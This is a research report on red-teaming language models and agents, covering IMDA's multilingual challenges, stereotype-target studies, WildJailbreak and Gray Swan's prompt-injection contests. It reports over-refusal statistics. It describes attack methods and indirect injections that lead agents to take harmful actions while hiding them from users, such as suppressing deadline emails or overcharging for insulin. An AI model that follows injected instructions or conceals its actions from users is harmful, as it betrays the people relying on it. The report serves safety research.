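Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), with Humane Intelligence, ran a red-teaming challenge in 2024 that recruited people for their knowledge of particular places. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, met in Singapore in November. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online over 12 days in December.

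Before testing began, the experts chose the kinds of bias that mattered most in their own countries, starting from the categories in a widely used American test. The Indian group added caste, which that test does not cover. The Vietnamese group pointed out that age bias in their country tends to favour the old over the young. These choices are good evidence that local people will look for different harms.

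Testers had to behave like ordinary users and avoid hacking techniques. One tester asked the model for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drinker Siva and the drug user Razif. These names suggest a Chinese, an Indian and a Malay man, so the conversation matched each ethnic group with a vice. A reader unfamiliar with Singapore could easily miss this.

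In another case, a Thai tester gave a model a false, insulting definition of an idiom about older women. The model repeated it, although Thais often use the phrase for someone who has become clever through experience. A judge who didn't know Thai well would probably have missed the mistake.

Each expert tested in both English and a regional language. The table shows the share of flagged answers that annotators accepted as biased.

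| Kind of bias | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Geography or national identity | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Wealth and social class | 46.2% | 66.2% |
| Specific to one country | 44.3% | 77.3% |
| All | 49.2% | 67.2% |

The gap is widest for biases specific to one country, as one would expect if models had learned to avoid the stereotypes common in English-language tests but not local ones. However, that row is based on only 198 flagged answers.

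Differences between the judges may also explain the gap. Staff connected with IMDA scored the English answers, while an annotator from each country scored the answers in regional languages. If the national annotators were more generous or recognized more of the biases, the acceptance rate would rise even if the models behaved identically in both languages. The rates also leave out every attempt that a tester did not flag. Because the testers used different prompts in each language, some of the gap may arise because they wrote more skilfully in their own. IMDA acknowledged that language competence had influenced the results and called its findings "indicative signals".

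Borderline cases made judging harder. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked for help finding a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged this as biased, but IMDA noted that many Indians look for a partner from their own region. Some testers forced a model to choose between two groups, and it may have picked whichever group was mentioned first. Several annotators would have preferred a sliding scale to a choice between harmful and not harmful.

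Annotators accepted about the same share of the answers flagged by experts (60.4%) and by online participants (60.8%). Experts averaged about 25 accepted answers each in a half-day event, compared with about six for each online participant. IMDA did not report how long the online participants worked, so the difference may reflect time and training more than expertise. A larger group of ordinary speakers may be a reasonable substitute for specialists, at least for finding stereotypes.

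### The same seven tasks in two languages

IMDA's next challenge, in January 2026, avoided several of these problems. More than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications, set up in English and then reproduced in a regional language. Success did not depend on a judge's opinion, because a tester either found the text or did not. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) also calculates success rates per attempt instead of per submission.

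| Kind of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting differences between languages and phrasings | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Exploiting the way a model breaks up text | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Relying on politeness, authority or local custom | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Disguising the request as another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

Safeguards were much weaker in regional languages than in English in one row, moderately weaker in another, and about equal in a third. Attacks that relied on politeness or custom worked less often in regional languages, although one would expect local knowledge to help most with such attacks. The common claim that safeguards are weaker outside English is therefore too broad, at least for the two open 27-billion-parameter models in this test.

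Weaknesses also differed between regional languages. Vietnamese testers found an approach that solved the easy tasks within 30 minutes, but had less success when they tried it on applications in other languages, such as Malay. A developer could not have learned about the Vietnamese weakness by hiring Malay speakers. This is a stronger argument for recruiting testers in many languages than the average gap with English is.

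### Attacking a stereotype about oneself

Some testers may know a harm because they have experienced it. Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul for *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026). South Koreans have a derogatory word for these universities, *jibangdae*, and often assume that their graduates are less able. The stereotype can affect hiring, friendships and marriage.

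The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express this prejudice. Most chose ChatGPT. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 (63%) successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Independent judges might have been stricter. In Singapore's 2024 challenge, annotators did not accept about 40% of the answers that experts had flagged.

Participants received general attack templates and filled them with situations from their own lives. One had worked as a private tutor and knew that parents in some neighbourhoods wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The tutor asked the chatbot to imagine what such a parent would tell a friend after interviewing a graduate of a *jibangdae* (regional university). Others noticed when a reply caused the same unease as a past insult and used that feeling to decide what to ask next. The average attack lasted 6.7 exchanges.

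Their experience also affected what they counted as harmful. Some replies described discrimination as a fact of life and advised graduates to overcome it by their own efforts. Participants consistently judged these harmful, although an outsider might have taken them for sensible advice. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. A preference model trained only on outsiders' choices could learn to reward such replies.

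The participants believed that outsiders could not have asked such probing questions, but the study did not test this with a comparison group, such as graduates of Seoul's leading universities using the same templates. It therefore shows how the participants' experience shaped their attacks, but not whether that experience made the attacks more successful.

### What the work costs the testers

Participants rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10 and their frustration at 5.75. Their distress rose by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, a large effect, and their negative emotions increased almost as much. They also became more conscious of the stigma and viewed their group less favorably. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly on average, but it tended to fall more among those who reported greater effort.

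Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. The task could hurt participants even when they failed at it, because they still had to keep arguing that people like themselves were inferior. But 14 of the 20 wanted more time for the task, and many felt proud of helping to protect others.

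These reactions occurred despite unusually careful precautions. Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, watched for distress during the session, offered a guided meditation and provided contacts for free counselling. No participant reported lasting distress, but the researchers measured the effects immediately after a single session, so the results are weak evidence about people who do this work every day.

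Each participant received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 per self-rated success. Red-teaming took 45 minutes, roughly a third of the session, so its share of the pay was about $5 per success, close to what Anthropic paid its crowdworkers in 2022. The rest of the pay covered surveys, training, rest and interviews. Precautions like these make testing by affected people more expensive, which partly explains the appeal of having language models imitate those people.

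In an argumentative essay rather than an empirical study, Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research compare red-teaming with social media moderation. Like red-teamers, moderators had to look at hateful and violent material, and companies long overlooked the effects on them. Platforms also often began by having their own employees decide what was harmful, and those employees tended to underestimate harms to women, racial minorities and other groups. Gillespie and colleagues warn that AI companies could repeat both mistakes.

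Testers' positions also affect what they can refuse or report. Employees usually have secure jobs but may be unable to turn down a red-teaming assignment or discuss their concerns in public. When companies outsource the work, often overseas, labour protections become harder to enforce. Experts may receive API credits or prestige instead of money. At DEF CON in 2023, the only prizes were three graphics cards, each worth $4,500.

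Gillespie and colleagues consider it particularly risky to ask marginalized people to explain their own marginalization, because the exchange can easily become transactional. The Korean participants did not generally describe their work as transactional, but they had volunteered for a study about their own experience, and several hoped their answers would improve future models. If no developer uses those answers, the participants will have gone through emotional strain for little benefit to their group.

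### From public findings to training data

Organizers of public events have mostly turned their findings into tests. The DEF CON team suggested that companies use its conversations to measure refusals and toxic answers, and IMDA planned to build tests of cultural bias from the 2024 challenge. This is partly because the public becomes involved late. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They found that participants could evaluate only systems that companies had already built and had no direct say in those still in development. The events did help teach the public how AI systems fail.

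The best evidence on training comes from *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Canadian AI company Cohere. The researchers paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 harmful prompts, known as the Aya red-teaming dataset. The writers worked from a list of harm categories and labelled each prompt as a global harm, which people anywhere would recognize, or a local harm, which requires knowledge of a culture or its history. One local prompt in Filipino asked why the Badjao, an indigenous people long excluded from education in the Philippines, should not go to school. Local harms made up 34% of the dataset, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

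The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Aya 23, in six of the languages:

1. They took 100 prompts per language, half global and half local.
2. Another model, Command R+, wrote variations on them.
3. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer.
4. The researchers mixed the resulting 5,457 safety examples with 30,000 general ones.
5. They fine-tuned Aya 23 on the preferred answers, then trained one version further with direct preference optimization.

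Only about 600 of the native speakers' prompts therefore went into the training, and models supplied the rest. Direct preference optimization compares the model with its starting version. Let a be the factor by which the model's probability of giving the preferred answer has changed, and b the same factor for the rejected answer. Training reduces the penalty −log σ(β(log a − log b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β controls how strongly the change counts. At the start, a and b are both 1, so the penalty is 0.69. If β is 1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one reduces the penalty to 0.22.

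On a set of English prompts translated into the other languages, fine-tuning alone reduced harmful answers by 56.6%, and fine-tuning with preference optimization added reduced them by 54.7%. On open-ended questions, GPT-4-based comparisons favoured the two versions over the original model 67.4% and 71% of the time, respectively. Much of this gain in general quality probably came from the 30,000 general examples. Translation quality fell slightly below the original model's.

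GPT-4 both chose the training answers and graded the trained model, so its grades partly measured how well the model had learned GPT-4's preferences. The researchers checked these grades by asking native speakers to judge a sample of answers to prompts kept out of training.

| Version of Aya 23 | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.8% | 56.7% |
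| Fine-tuned | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| Fine-tuned, then preference optimization | 14.4% | 30.5% |

Native speakers judged about twice as many answers harmful as GPT-4 did. They still saw a large improvement. By their count, harmful answers fell by 55% after fine-tuning and 46% after both steps, compared with 64% and 53% by GPT-4's. Aakanksha and colleagues took the table as support for using GPT-4 as a judge. The table supports GPT-4's ranking of the three versions, but a developer relying on GPT-4's absolute figures would have thought one answer in nine was harmful after fine-tuning, when native speakers put it at one in four.

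After both training steps, harmful answers fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi but by only 32.1% in French, where answers to local prompts became more harmful. The researchers did not know why. An average over six languages would have hidden this increase.

They also trained separate versions on only global or only local harms. The results below are GPT-4's judgments of the versions trained with preference optimization.

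| Safety examples used in training | Harmful answers to global prompts | Harmful answers to local prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Local only | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Both | 12.9% | 10.6% |

Local examples gave the best protection even against global harms. This is the most direct evidence that culturally specific knowledge produces better training data, but it is fragile. A mixture of local and global examples did no better than global examples alone, which would be surprising if local examples were much more useful. With fine-tuning alone, the advantage of local over global examples shrank to 1.7 points on global prompts and 0.5 points on local ones. Chance differences between training runs could explain some of the pattern.

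The tests mainly measured robustness to similar attacks, because the test prompts were written by the same people as the training prompts or translated from their prompts. The study also had no comparison model trained on an equal number of harmful prompts written in English by a company's staff and then machine-translated. The improvement therefore shows that native speakers' prompts can be turned into useful safety data, but it doesn't show that they are better than this cheaper substitute.

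Later experiments by NASK, a Polish research institute, address part of this gap using RefusEU, a dataset covering refusals in 12 European languages. Models that learned to refuse only in English did not become reliably safe in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Training in several languages could improve safety without reducing general performance. This is a good reason to include many languages in safety training, but translated examples might provide the same benefit for harms that every culture recognizes. Native speakers are harder to replace for prompts like the one about the Badjao, because someone has to think of such a prompt before it can be translated.

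## Training data taken from ordinary users' chats

When ordinary users try to get round a chatbot's rules, no organizer recruits them, chooses their topics, limits their time or pays them per success, so their attempts are free of the distortions that bonuses and instructions caused in earlier studies. But the chat logs don't include labels or examples of what the chatbot should have answered.

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) turned such attempts into training data. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and three universities, built WildJailbreak, a public set of about 262,000 prompts with answers, and tested which parts of it made a model safer.

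### From chat logs to training prompts

The method, called WildTeaming, starts from two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

1. The researchers took single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. They kept a prompt only if it drew a harmful answer from a model with light safety training, which left 16,854 prompts.
2. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics, meaning ways of disguising or reframing a harmful request.
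3. GPT-4 went through all the prompts, separated each underlying request from the tactics around it, and defined new tactics where the list fell short. It recorded 105,438 uses of tactics.
4. A program grouped tactics with similar definitions, leaving 5,688 distinct ones.
5. GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model, rewrote simple harmful requests, each time using two to seven randomly chosen tactics.
6. Two filters discarded rewrites that had drifted off topic or become harmless.

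GPT-4 wrote the underlying requests and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, so users supplied only the tactics. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting prompts do not fully resemble what real users write.

The first step probably also missed many of the best-disguised attacks. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's moderation tool on adversarial prompts and reported an F1 score of only 6.8 out of 100 for detecting harmful ones. Jiang and colleagues recovered some of these attacks by including conversations in which the tool flagged only the chatbot's answer. Their method did not cover attacks that develop over several messages.

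### Users' tactics compared with crowdworkers'

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4 to count tactics in older datasets too, including a sample of Anthropic's crowdworker data.

| Source | Prompts | Distinct tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chats | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.26 |
| An earlier collection of jailbreaks found in the wild | 666 | 510 | 6.57 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 500 | 66 | 1.77 |

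The sample of user chats was 34 times as large as the sample of crowdworkers' prompts, so comparing their totals of 5,688 and 66 tactics is unfair. The middle row gives a better comparison. Its 666 jailbreaks also came from people acting on their own, and they contained nearly eight times as many distinct tactics as 500 of the crowdworkers' prompts.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the counting method. The user prompts had all succeeded against a model, while the crowdworkers rated most of their own attacks as failures. GPT-4's starting list of tactics also came from user chats, so it may have recognized users' habits more readily. The crowdworkers had less need for elaborate tactics, since many of them attacked a chatbot with little protection, while the people in WildChat were talking to ChatGPT, which already had safety training. Dinan's workers likewise wrote subtler messages once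 the classifier improved.

The variety also helped with attacks. Against a 2023 version of GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded on 79.9% of harmful goals, compared with 78.6% for PAIR, a leading automated method. When the researchers asked for up to five different successful attacks per goal within 30 tries, WildTeaming's average success rate was 60.1%, compared with 44.9% for PAIR.

### Four kinds of example

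WildJailbreak combines harmful and harmless requests, each in a plain and an adversarial form.

| Part | Examples | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | To refuse a direct harmful request |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | To answer a question that only sounds harmful |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | To refuse a harmful request in disguise |
| Adversarial harmless | 78,706 | To answer a harmless request written like a jailbreak |

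The two harmless parts are the usual remedy for over-refusal. The fourth part extends this remedy from prompts about suspicious subjects to prompts written in a suspicious style, so that the model does not learn to refuse every elaborate prompt.

To test the parts of the safety data, Jiang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model several times, changing only that data. Every version also learned from the same 300,000 ordinary examples, from which the researchers had removed refusals.

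| Safety data | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers to jailbreaks from the earlier collection | Harmful answers to WildJailbreak's test jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
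| Harmful only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

A model trained to refuse plain harmful requests still complied with most of the test jailbreaks. When trained only on jailbreaks, it answered a fifth of plain harmful requests, even though these are easier to recognize. When its training data had no harmless examples, it refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

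Harmless examples also improved safety. On jailbreaks from the earlier collection, the model trained only on harmful examples failed 36.7% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the model trained on all four parts. On WildJailbreak's own jailbreaks, the first model failed only 0.2% of the time, the lowest rate of all, so testing on those alone would have made it look the safest. It had probably learned to recognize the style of WildJailbreak's attacks, which did not help when the style changed.

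### How much data the model needed

In a second series, the researchers halved the ordinary data and varied the amount of safety data, drawing equally on all four parts. The last column gives the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Safety examples | Plain requests | Earlier jailbreaks | WildJailbreak's jailbreaks | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
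| 0 | 69.2% | 74.7% | 72.5% | 0.4% | 49.2 |
| 2,000 | 6.9% | 33.7% | 9.5% | 8.8% | 48.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% | 3.6% | 48.8 |
| 60,000 | 2.5% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 48.7 |

The first 2,000 examples brought most of the improvement on plain requests. Resistance to the earlier jailbreaks took much more data, and the failure rate on them more than halved between 2,000 and 60,000 examples. Over-refusal rose at first and then fell, perhaps because the model quickly learned to refuse but needed more examples to learn when not to.

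In this series, the type of data also mattered independently of its quantity. The model trained on 60,000 plain examples and no adversarial ones failed on 46.3% of the earlier jailbreaks, compared with 14.3% for the model trained on 60,000 mixed examples.

General ability hardly changed. In the larger experiment, adding 200,000 safety examples raised the MMLU score from 49.5 to 49.7 and a programming score from 36.4 to 38.7, but lowered a school mathematics score from 35.0 to 33.0. Similarly, *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a later open model, shows that removing its safety data lowered its safety scores and left most other skills about the same.

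### What the experiments can and cannot separate

These experiments, called ablations, are better evidence about the value of training data than the before-and-after comparisons that Meta and Microsoft published. Between two releases of a model, a company may change the safety data, the other data, the training method and the testers, and any of these could explain an improvement. Jiang and colleagues changed only the safety data, so a difference as large as that between 14.0% and 43.7% almost certainly comes from that data. Differences of a few percentage points could be chance, since the results sometimes got slightly worse as the researchers added data.

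Before-and-after comparisons can be misleading, as a later model shows. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes open models trained partly on WildJailbreak. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model refused 25.6% of the dataset's test jailbreaks at its first release and 71.7% in version 3.1. The only change was that the developers continued reinforcement learning for longer, on mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general chat. If they had also added a red team's findings, those findings would probably have been credited with the improvement.

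The ablations show that adversarial examples are valuable, but not that users are the best source of tactics, because Jiang and colleagues did not use the same method to build a version of WildJailbreak from tactics that crowdworkers, employees or GPT-4 had devised.

The researchers also trained a model on Anthropic's crowdworker data instead of WildJailbreak. Harmful answers to plain requests fell only from 59.1% to 45.3%, and failures on the earlier jailbreaks stayed about the same, at 68.0%. The crowdworkers' attacks may not be the only reason for these weak results. The researchers trained the model to copy the preferred answers in the data, and Chehbouni and colleagues found most of those answers unacceptable.

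The answers paired with jailbreak prompts in training data can matter a great deal. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training a reasoning model on successful jailbreaks paired with bare refusals reduced the average attack success rate only from 66.7% to 62.6%. Replacing the refusals with detailed reasoning about the threat worked much better.

Rao and colleagues avoided the problem of poor answers by training a classifier to recognize harmful prompts, which requires only labeled prompts. Their training set of 86,759 items included 1,888 real user prompts and 9,491 prompts that paid annotators had written for older datasets, including Anthropic's. They removed each source in turn.

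| Training data for the classifier | Average F1 on public tests of prompts | F1 on the team's own test of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86.1 | 88.9 |
| Without user prompts | 83.9 | 88.7 |
| Without annotators' prompts | 84.8 | 86.8 |

Both sources helped, but on different tasks, so a developer with access to both has good reason to use both. Much of the loss from removing user prompts came from one public test, ToxicChat, where F1 fell by 10.3 points. ToxicChat's prompts also come from real users, so this result measures robustness to inputs similar to the training data, but that is the relevant kind for a company whose product serves real users. The annotators' prompts mattered more for judging chatbots' answers, where removing them cut the average score on public tests from 82.4 to 76.4.

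### Models trained on WildJailbreak since 2024

Later results with WildJailbreak have varied widely, but the dataset is still in use. It supplies a third of the 10,000-example training mix in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026).

The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 refused 39.0% of the test jailbreaks, although its training data contained about 41,000 WildJailbreak prompts. The ordinary chat version of the same size refused 69.1%. This test is stricter than the 2024 one because it counts any answer other than a refusal as a failure, even a safe one. WildJailbreak also made up less than 2% of the reasoning model's fine-tuning examples, compared with 40% in Jiang's main experiment. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, wrote new answers to the WildJailbreak prompts. A smaller model derived from R1 refused 13.7% of the test jailbreaks, so R1's answers may have been poor examples for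 teaching refusal.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using WildJailbreak's harmful prompts for reinforcement learning. The team had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer each prompt eight times and kept only prompts that drew both safe and unsafe answers. When the reward depended on safety alone, 99.7% of the trained model's answers were safe, but it refused 96.6% of the time. The team then added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing. The resulting model refused 5.3% of the time and gave safe answers 86.5% of the time, compared with 12.9% and 47.5% for the original model. Both runs used prompts from the same two parts of the dataset, so the drop in refusals came from the new reward. These safety figures come from one AI judge. A second judge, Rao's classifier, rated 98.1% of the final model's answers safe.

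### Newer attacks

Most of these safety results come from WildJailbreak's own test set, whose jailbreaks use the same pool of tactics as the training data. The underlying requests differ from those in the training data, but they come from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that HarmBench and a similar list overuse openly suspicious wording that even unskilled attackers rarely use. A model can do well on such prompts partly by reacting to the wording.

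Researchers now also test models against newer attacks. *ReSI* trains on WildJailbreak, uses the dataset's test set to measure resistance to familiar attacks, and also tests against attackers that adapt to the model's replies. A model that resists an old attack can still be vulnerable to a new one. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a 2023 attack succeeded 11.7% of the time against a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, while the more recent ActorBreaker succeeded 41.7% of the time.

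One advantage of user chats is that new ones keep arriving. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and did not update it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Weekly retraining largely solved this. At a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand, the detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks with retraining and 4% without it. The detector labelled the new examples itself, which worked as well as having people label them all. The method depends on jailbreaks changing gradually, because a detector cannot correctly label an attack that looks like nothing it has seen. The study covered only reusable, single-message jailbreaks, and the researchers simulated part of the timeline from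 votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks.

### Consent and privacy

The companies that run chatbots have the best data of this kind, but outsiders cannot use it. Piet and colleagues considered live user traffic the most accurate test for a detector but ruled it out because of privacy restrictions. Independent researchers depend on the few public collections, whose users may not be typical.

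WildTeaming reduces the privacy risk by taking only the tactics from the logs, not the conversations themselves. Consent is a harder problem, because even a user who agrees to have a chat recorded may not expect it to become red-teaming material. Unlike a crowdworker, that user receives no pay and no warning about the work. The ethical statement in *WildTeaming at Scale* covers misuse of the dataset but not the consent of the people whose tactics it contains. To limit misuse, Jiang and colleagues planned to give WildJailbreak only to researchers who accepted its terms and could justify their need for it.

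## Gray Swan's prize competitions, 2025 and 2026

Unlike chat logs, prize competitions record which attacks succeeded, because somebody has to judge each attack before paying for it. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run such competitions on its Arena website since September 2024. AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have sponsored them.

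Other organizers had held prize contests before. Learn Prompting collected more than 600,000 malicious prompts in its first HackAPrompt contest and offered $100,000 in prizes for the second. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) describes a contest to attack models that already had several defences.

### 1.8 million attempts on AI agents

Gray Swan's first large competition against AI agents ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get an agent to break its rules, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. The agents ran on 22 models from eight companies and worked in 44 simulated scenarios. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that had to keep each patient's records private from other patients.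 In another, it sold insulin, and competitors had to make it charge ten times the legal maximum. Every model failed at least once in every scenario.

Several of the models were still unreleased, so their developers could have acted on the findings before launch. An AI judge ruled on each submission, and experts from the British and American government institutes heard appeals.

Zou and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 5.7% for direct requests to the agent, 27.1% for instructions hidden in material that the agent read, and 12.7% overall. These rates are per user session, and a session can contain many attempts. This probably explains most of the gap between the overall rate and the 3.4% obtained by dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts.

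The $171,800 prize fund rewarded people for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. According to the rules in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, $10,000 of it was for over-refusals, which a contest that pays only for successful attacks would not collect. The 20 people who found the most over-refusals earned $500 each, and each person's examples had to be meaningfully distinct.

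### How 4,700 attacks became a private benchmark

Zou and colleagues turned the best attacks into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. They first used a stricter AI judge to discard weak successes, then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario. That left 4,700 attacks, close to the maximum of 4,840 for 22 models and 44 scenarios.

They then tried the attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. A single attack made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario.

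Gray Swan kept the benchmark private so that developers could not train on the attacks and attackers could not reuse them.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark on which a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953^100). The 63% figure suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others, so extra attempts on those mostly failed.

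By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting ART results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company's models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish them.

### Hijacking an agent without the user noticing

The next major contest dealt only with indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some agents used tools such as a shopping system, some wrote code, and others operated a computer through its screen.

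To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attack must make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user never learns that anything is wrong.

Competitors could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers rarely have. The organizers also asked developers to switch off separate filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. The results therefore describe the models rather than the products people use.

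### How the organizers collected the attacks

Each competitor saw the models under random aliases, listed alphabetically, and started with the first. This kept people from choosing a model because of its reputation. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of attackers and a model's attack success rate. Competitors could still switch between models, so a model that seemed weak could attract more attempts.

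The organizers deleted duplicates only when the text, model and scenario were all the same, so changing one character was enough to avoid deletion. In a later analysis, they found a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all written by one person, that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

A program and a language model assessed most attacks. The program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, for example by comparing its command with the target command. The model then scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, one of which was always concealment. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both, seven used only the program and two used only the model. A programmatic check leaves less room for disagreement than the human ratings in Anthropic's 2022 study.

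The model judge was more open to question. Its pass mark of 7 came from experience in earlier contests, and the organizers did not test it on this data. The judge also lowered the official rates considerably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of cases but passed the reply test in only about half of those, so its official rate was 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the reply test in about a quarter of such cases, so its official rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action roughly 2% of the time. A developer would want to train on the cases that failed the reply test too, because a customer's data has still gone to a thief even if the agent admits sending it.

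### Three per cent or thirteen

A competitor could talk to an agent, see what it did and then decide whether to ask for a ruling. Each conversation counted as a chat, and each request for a ruling as a submission. Excluding duplicates, 8,648 attacks succeeded.

| What the rate divides by | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Submissions | 67,634 | 12.8% |

The second rate is four times the first because competitors submitted only about one chat in four, presumably mostly those that looked promising. The rate per chat better measures how much effort an attacker needs. It may be slightly too low, since nobody judged the other 204,000 chats and a few competitors may have overlooked a success.

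The rates for individual models are also per chat, and ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting by scenario makes even the strongest model look vulnerable. Competitors beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between the success rate of attacks on a model and the model's score on a difficult science test was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with only 13 models. Differences between companies were more consistent, which suggests that training methods matter. However, a contest cannot show which part of a company's training was responsible.

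### Successes kept pace with attempts

For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in a straight line as attempts accumulated. If competitors had been running out of ideas, the line would have flattened. Another week would therefore probably have produced many more than the 8,648 successes recorded. In Dinan and colleagues' 2019 experiment, attackers succeeded less often with each round because the researchers kept retraining the classifier. Gray Swan's contestants faced the same models throughout, so an approach that worked once could keep working.

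For the same reason, the straight line is poor evidence that people kept finding new weaknesses. Someone who reuses a successful approach across scenarios adds to the total each time. For several models, successes began to rise faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues think competitors may have found effective approaches then and reused them. The organizers also added new scenarios partway through, where competitors could try old approaches again.

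### Fifty people did most of the work

The 50 most active competitors, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the chats, submissions and successes, a concentration similar to that among Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022. These 50 averaged about 150 successes each, while the other 414 averaged two or three. The results are better evidence of what a few dozen skilled attackers can do than of the benefits of a crowd of hundreds.

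An open call was still useful for finding those few dozen. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer, who would not have been an obvious choice for a company's list of invited experts. In 2025, Gray Swan offered the ten people with the most successes fast-tracked job interviews at the company and at the UK AI Security Institute, so a contest can also test candidates for internal teams.

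### What a successful attack costs

The $40,000 in prizes works out to about $4.60 for each of the 8,648 successes. The equivalent figure for the 2025 competition is about $2.80, although some of that money rewarded over-refusals and newcomers. Neither figure includes platform, staff or computing costs, which made up most of the total cost of Anthropic's 2022 project.

For comparison, *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes hiring seven expert red-teamers through a specialist company to attack a simulated banking agent. They worked for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000 and submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 succeeded against at least one model.

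| Source of attacks | Payments | Successes | Payment per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 agent competition | $171,800 | about 62,000 | $2.80 |
| Prompt injection competition | $40,000 | 8,648 | $4.60 |
| Seven hired experts | about $20,000 | 386 | $52 |

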